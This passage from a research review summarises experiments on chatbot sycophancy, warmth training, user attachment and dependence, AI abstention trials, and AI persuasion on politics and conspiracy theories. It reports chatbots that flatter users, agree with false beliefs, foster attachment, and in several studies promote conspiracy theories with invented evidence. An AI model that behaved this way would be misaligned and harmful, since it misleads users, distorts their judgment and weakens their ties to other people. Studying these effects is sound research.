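Another set of experiments did include a control group. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people hold short conversations with chatbots, mostly about divisive political issues. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Participants rated their opinion and certainty before and after. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model and the issues of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

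Flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots made them less so. Criticism may therefore also have produced part of the gap in the quarrel experiments. People who talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, and they preferred the flattering one when given a choice. A biased adviser that seems neutral is a problem for individual control because the user has no obvious reason to seek a second opinion.

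The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. The effect of one-sided facts fits the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misleads a careful reasoner by choosing which true facts to report. The results suggest that a company could make a chatbot present both sides and still keep it pleasant.

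### Training a chatbot to be warm

It may be hard to train a chatbot to be kinder without making it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on real chatbot replies that were rewritten to be friendlier and were meant to keep the same content. The training data came from only 1,617 conversations, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

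They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

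The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Such tests can therefore fail to detect the problem, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Simply telling a model to be warm also tended to cause errors, but less consistently.

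Cheng and colleagues found that tone made little difference when they kept the verdict fixed and changed only its style. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the style in training and found that the answers changed too. These findings are compatible. A neutral tone does little to protect someone from a flattering answer, but training a model to sound warm can make such answers more common. The warmth experiments did not include users who might act on the errors, and a company might avoid some of those errors by also training on examples of kind but firm correction.

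### Beyond one conversation

These experiments measured people only within minutes of the conversation. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that their sister is to blame may feel differently after a night's sleep, or after hearing her side. A small effect repeated every evening could also add up, or the user could learn to discount praise that never varies. Measurements taken at the end of one conversation can't distinguish these possibilities, so in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people receiving sycophantic advice for three weeks.

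Outside an experiment, people also choose when to ask for advice. Those who most want to hear that they are right may ask most often, and flattery may affect them differently from the average volunteer with a minor quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues use the word "dependence" in their title, but they measured trust and a stated intention to use the chatbot again for similar questions. People can trust a good dentist and plan to return without being dependent. To detect dependence, researchers would have to observe whether participants come back to the chatbot, whether they stop calling other people, and what happens when they try to quit.

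## Trials lasting weeks: attachment, dependence and what happens when the chatbot is taken away

Dependence takes time to develop, so researchers have to follow the same people for longer than one conversation to detect it. In several recent trials, volunteers talked to a chatbot regularly for two to six weeks, and in one they gave up chatbots for two weeks. Some people use a companion app for months or years, but these shorter trials can still show whether a chatbot's appeal lasts and whether people miss it.

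### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people took part in a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

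Researchers usually make a chatbot friendlier by giving it written instructions or retraining it. A steering vector lets them adjust its friendliness by degrees. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. If *a* is the original list and *v* is the steering vector, the next layer receives *a* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot gets the full vector, at 0.5 half, and at 0 it behaves as usual. A negative λ subtracts the vector and makes it colder and more formal.

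To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a distant reply to the same message. An algorithm adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses from −1 to 1. At high doses the chatbot also joked and talked about experiences it claimed to have had.

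In a separate test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily warmer and more humanlike as the steering got stronger, while its replies stayed about as coherent. Strongly steered models also barely changed when simulated users asked them to behave differently. Their scores for relationship-seeking changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models following written instructions.

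The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. In other experiments, training models to be warmer similarly made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. Sycophancy may therefore account for some of the effects of relationship-seeking in these trials.

### Enjoyment fades while attachment grows

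Participants rated every conversation and answered questions about attachment once a week. The table shows the average difference, on scales from 0 to 100, between people who had relationship-seeking chatbots (doses of 0.5 and 1) and people who had cold chatbots (−0.5 and −1).

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
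| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease that people feel around robots that look almost human. They tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

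They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same kind of behaviour. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and scores were rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies were therefore moving their models towards the dose that produced the most attachment, whether or not they intended to.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. About half of this change came from lower ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots, and the rest from higher ratings of the cold ones. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of first conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will prefer a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. But a company that waited a month before comparing them would probably have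 made the same choice, because the relationship-seeking chatbots were still ahead at the end.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This measure of separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster at higher doses, even as people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been sorry to finish a paid study, which 93% of participants said they enjoyed, but that would not explain why distress rose faster with friendlier chatbots.

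At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the friendly and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. The goodbyes probably reflect both attachment and politeness.

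### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret fading enjoyment and growing separation distress as a sign that wanting was separating from liking, as in Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction. They sorted participants by how both had changed over the month. For 23%, distress rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency was forming.

This share is less alarming given how common each trend was on its own. Distress rose for 68% of all participants, and enjoyment fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by coincidence, which is more than did.

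The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one. When they also discussed emotional topics with it, there was one more case for every 11 people.

Even this is indirect evidence about wanting. Berridge and Robinson could judge wanting by whether their rats made an effort to eat, but participants in this trial were paid to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they couldn't chat for longer than they had planned, or try to stop and fail. The trial shows that people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, which may be how dependence begins, but it doesn't show that anyone lost control of their use. Kirk and colleagues think their findings are better described as a chatbot crowding out healthier activities than as severe addiction.

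The growing attachment is more worrying because the study found no lasting benefit from the relationship. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection before and after the month. People with relationship-seeking chatbots ended with the same emotional health as people with cold ones, and the margin of error rules out a difference larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health did not differ significantly either. Relationship-seeking chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

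The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. After a month, those who discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The emotional group did about as well as people in the other trial, who had taken part in only one session, while the politics group did better than both. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but lacked a benefit that the political ones had. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

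Memory made surprisingly little difference. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated how well it seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. The effects may have been weak partly because relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised even without memory. Four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may also give a chatbot little worth remembering.

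### Flattery and other people

A chatbot that does little for someone's own health could still change how they feel about their friends and family. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those given a chatbot used it every other day to discuss personal matters, such as relationships, careers and habits. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, a middle condition that the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked.

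People were generally more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to a chatbot. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with others, so the chatbot seems to have made them less satisfied with that time.

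Ibrahim and colleagues think people began to judge their friends by a higher standard. People felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction, though the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested whether a sycophantic chatbot turns users against the people they complain about. After one conversation with it, participants blamed the other person no more than they did after a neutral conversation. This doesn't rule out such an effect after many conversations.

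The effects on advice-seeking and satisfaction were both small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so other teams should try to replicate that result. If the effects are real, they matter for individual control because friends and family are a check on a flattering chatbot. Someone who finds it tiring to explain a quarrel to a friend may discuss it only with the chatbot, and never hear that they were being unfair.

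Many people also choose flattery when they have an alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Participants chose after short first conversations, which is when relationship-seeking chatbots had their largest advantage in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so some people might choose differently after a month.

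### A month with ChatGPT

The form and subject of the conversation could also matter, as well as the chatbot's personality. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, tested both in the 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

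People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. This result is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the extra time people spent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) discusses an earlier version of the ChatGPT paper and describes these associations as small. Heavy use could still help a company decide which users to check on, even if it does not cause the worse outcomes.

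According to the earlier version, participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less during the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and found that the topic of conversation did affect whom people wanted to talk to. At the start, 25.4% of participants said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues and 82.1% said they would choose a human (they could choose both). After 28 days, 31.9% said they would choose AI and 76.5% a human.

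The share choosing AI rose among people who had to discuss personal topics, and it also rose, from 24.9% to 34.4%, among those who could talk about anything, which is closest to ordinary use. It hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. The two analyses are compatible. A month of conversation changed which kind of partner people said they would choose, but the assigned topics did not measurably make them lonelier or more dependent.

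Both analyses cover an unusually diligent group. The researchers excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, including 644 who had missed too many daily tasks. Some of those people may have stopped because they disliked the chatbot, so the average effect on everyone who tried it could be smaller than in these analyses.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on how easily such preferences change. People first said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

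Even people who had originally asked for a human shifted towards AI. But people who had asked for an AI and got a human stranger also became more willing to choose a human. A single conversation can move preferences in either direction, which suggests that these people's preferences were not yet fixed. The experiments don't show whether this also holds for someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year.

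### Word games, fellow students and a well-being app

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether Replika, a popular companion app, is unusually habit-forming. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users felt a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game players, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

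Four weeks later, the researchers asked who had carried on. Among the 65 people from each group who replied, 62% had continued with the word games and 22% with Replika. By then, 26 people were still playing and 6 were still chatting. For most of these volunteers, three weeks with a companion app did not create a lasting habit. The result also suggests that people who say they are more likely to seek AI companionship may never do so.

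However, continued use is a measure of habit rather than lost control, since a person who solves a crossword every morning may be happy to do so. The participants had also joined a paid study, whereas people who download a companion app are usually looking for company. The 31 Replika users whom the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable did not report greater social effects than the rest, but they were too few to rule out a rare harm.

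Companion chatbots have also done worse than contact with real people. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) reports a trial with 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

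De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human partners. De Freitas also describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt this relief each day during a week of use, but it did not accumulate. The results are consistent with each other if chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while without changing how lonely people generally are.

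A chatbot designed to support mental health had more encouraging results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks how users are feeling and suggests activities such as writing in a journal, walking in nature or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By the end, students with the app rated their positive feelings a third of a standard deviation higher than students on the waiting list did. They also gained slightly in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster than the other group's. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

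Several of these results were only just statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, owns shares in it. Because the other students were only put on a waiting list, the trial can't show whether the chatbot, the activities or the expectation of feeling better helped. Still, Flourish encourages people to do things with others, while the relationship-seeking chatbots encouraged people to bond with the chatbot, which may partly explain why the results differed.

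### When a company changes a companion

Unlike paid volunteers, who know from the start that their conversations will end, users of a commercial app may lose a companion without warning when the company updates it. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after two such updates, when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature and when OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both updates caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if their companion were gone. In both groups, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among users who had written about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

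Reddit posts come from people who feel strongly enough to write them, so they can't show how common such grief is. De Freitas also describes a survey of Replika users, who expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They did not expect that losing it would disappoint them noticeably more than losing other favourite products. This supports the view that they would feel they had lost someone, and not just a good service.

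De Freitas explains these reactions with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, an attached person tries to stay close to the other person, becomes distressed when they are separated, turns to them for comfort, and gains the confidence to explore. Attachment is not a disorder, and a toddler who cries when a parent leaves may also play more boldly when the parent is in the room.

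Separation distress alone therefore does not show that a relationship with a chatbot is harmful. It also matters whether the person gains confidence, and De Freitas considers the evidence for this the most tentative part of the argument. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more distressed at losing the chatbot but no healthier.

These reactions also make collective control harder, because changing a companion that harms some users may hurt many others who are attached to it.

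### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people who use ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks stop using it. They recruited 625 Americans who used it for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

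Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small difference, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also met others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt they had more social support. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the difference between the groups grew over the two weeks. Their working time, emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

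Participants' written answers suggest how a chatbot used for practical tasks could affect loneliness, even if nobody treats it as a friend. Some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. These exchanges are trivial individually, but together they help people stay in touch. Only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life, so the average effect may come from a minority of participants.

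The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have made the groups less comparable, though adjusting for this gave similar results. Everyone had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt unable to manage without it, who matter most for a study of dependence, may have declined.

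Most participants managed to stay away. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) kept to the rules for the whole period, as far as the researchers could tell. Counting everyone who dropped out as having failed would lower this to 70%. On average, people did not feel worse during the two weeks. If most regular users were addicted, we might expect more of them to give in and people to feel worse.

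Two weeks after the experiment, people who had gone two weeks without AI were still less lonely than those who had gone one day without it, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported spending much less time using AI, but ChatGPT's records did not confirm this. Among the 172 people in the two-week group who shared their records, average use was 68 minutes lower in the fortnight after the experiment than in the fortnight before it, but this change did not differ significantly from the change in the one-day group. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the records may have been too few and too variable to detect a real difference.

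### Comparison with social media

Zhao and colleagues based their design on experiments in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. According to Zhao and colleagues, those experiments found that leaving social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being. People who were paid to take a break from Facebook also used it less after the payments ended.

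Lower use after a break is a sign of habit. If using an app today makes someone more likely to use it tomorrow, several weeks without it should weaken the urge to open it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut down on their app use, and these people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped. Since a habit can be welcome, economists look for separate evidence of a self-control problem. In another part of the experiment, the researchers offered participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Many set limits and their use fell, which suggests they had been using the apps more than they wanted.

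The table compares the results for social media with those for AI assistants.

| Possible sign of a problem | Social media | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| People socialise more when they stop | Yes | Yes |
| People feel better when they stop | Yes, somewhat | Less lonely, but no significant change in emotional state |
| People use it less after a break | Yes | Yes by their own account, but not confirmed by usage records |
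| People choose to limit their own use | Yes, many do | Not tested in these trials |

On this evidence, there is a stronger case for calling social media addictive than AI assistants. Only the social media experiments tested whether people use a product more than they would like to, which is the part of addiction closest to individual control. Both products seem to replace some contact with other people, but a product can do that without being hard to give up.

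The comparison with social media is not entirely fair, though, because most people in the ChatGPT experiment used it for practical tasks, while people often open social media for entertainment or company. Companion apps would be a closer match. The trial that compared one with word games found little sign that new users formed a lasting habit, but none of these trials asked established users of companion apps to stop.

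A better test would recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot every day. Researchers would pay a randomly chosen half to stop for several weeks, offer everyone a way to limit their own use, and measure use from records instead of participants' memories. They would probably need to offer more than $40 a week, since the people who find it hardest to stop are the least likely to accept that. They would also need to watch for distress, because some participants might experience the break as a bereavement.

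## Experiments on persuasion: how far a conversation moves beliefs and actions

A chatbot that flatters its users changes their opinions as a side effect. A company or campaign can also instruct a chatbot to argue for a policy, candidate or product, and users may never see the instruction. Researchers have run large experiments on how far such conversations change people's beliefs and, more recently, on whether they change what people do.

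In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement before and right after the conversation, and in some studies again about a month later. Researchers compare the change with that in a control group, because people's answers can drift when they consider the same question twice.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In December 2025, *Science* published the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 models, from small open ones to commercial systems such as GPT-4.5. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points.

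A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages in two American studies, but those studies were smaller and could have missed a difference of this size.

The table shows how much several changes to the chatbot added to its persuasive effect.

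| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | +2.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend across all the models. The researchers found a similar trend among open models they had trained to chat in the same way, but not among commercial models, which their makers train further using unpublished methods. The newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5), which is probably a much larger model. An update can therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive, and outsiders might learn of this only by running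 their own experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest score. This model resembles a preference model, except that it predicts a change of opinion instead of approval. Training chatbots to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

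Selecting replies raised the effect of one small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, according to the preprint of the same title by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). This made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Such a method would be hard to police because many small open models can run on a laptop, outside any company's control. In this experiment, however, the predictor used to select replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not achieve the result alone.

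Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers tried telling the chatbot what each participant thought and why, and training it on details such as age and party. No method added more than one point. But a companion app could learn far more than this about a user in a year of conversation, so the result may not apply to chatbots with long memories.

### Facts, true and false

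Hackenburg and colleagues compared several rhetorical strategies with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Two methods from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens at length.

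The strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, too many for most people to check in a nine-minute chat. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10.

Another AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older version. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

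Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot "has to start grasping at straws" once it has run out of accurate evidence.

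The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not increase its persuasive effect, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A developer might therefore be able to make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive. Less reassuringly, the finding also suggests that users found false claims about as convincing as true ones.

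### Voters in three countries

On the same day, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. They instructed the chatbots to be respectful and factual and to argue for one of two main candidates. In the American experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

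| Vote | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump |
| Canada, parliament, 2025 | about 1,500 | Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by up to about 10 points |
| Poland, president, 2025 | about 2,100 | Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by up to about 10 points |
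| Massachusetts, legalising psychedelic drugs, 2024 | about 500 | More than 10 points |

The American figures by candidate are from an interview with Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, and the Canadian and Polish figures are from The Star's *Studies* (2025). Americans' views may have shifted least because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. That would fit the large effect on the less familiar question of psychedelic drugs, and Scientific American's report that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

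In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested chatbots that were not allowed to cite facts. The persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. This is stronger evidence that facts persuade people than the correlation in the British experiments, because here the researchers removed the facts.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". A company could give both parties the same chatbot and instructions and still misinform one side's audience more.

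Rand estimates in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they intended to vote. These figures do not show how they actually voted. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so knowing this did not fully protect them.

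In the American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, chatbots might be better at spreading truth than falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The researchers checked the theories and rated about nine in ten as false.

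The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had its usual safeguards removed and was allowed to lie. This model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, so arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects and complied 97% of the time when told to promote the theory. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

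People also tended to think better of the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories than of the one that argued against them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it told them more they had not heard before, and considered it no more biased. Users' ratings of the conversation would therefore not reveal which chatbot had misled them.

Truth did have some advantages. The chatbot without safeguards changed belief by 40 points or more for 16% of people when it argued against a theory, but for only 7% when it argued for one. After the experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The person whose belief had reached 99% fell to 10%. But this correction came immediately, from a chatbot with access to exactly what the first one had claimed, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

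Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of conversations, it did not promote the theory and often argued against it. In the rest, it still had about two thirds of the effect of the version that could lie. It seems to have done so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much like the agreeable chatbot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

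The fourth experiment compared four leading models of early 2026, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. When instructed to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can build a chatbot that resists such instructions. Of the claims each model made, 89% of Gemini's were false, 82% of Grok's and 41% of Claude's. Yet Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two, which again suggests that lying more does not make a chatbot more persuasive.

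Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference. The researchers did not assign these traits, so frequent use may not cause the resistance.

The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the chatbot argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, when the chatbot argued for it. Many people who found the theory more believable after the conversation still did not want to endorse it in public.

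### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured real actions in two studies with 14,779 British adults. Without revealing their aim, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. The control group talked about neutral topics such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

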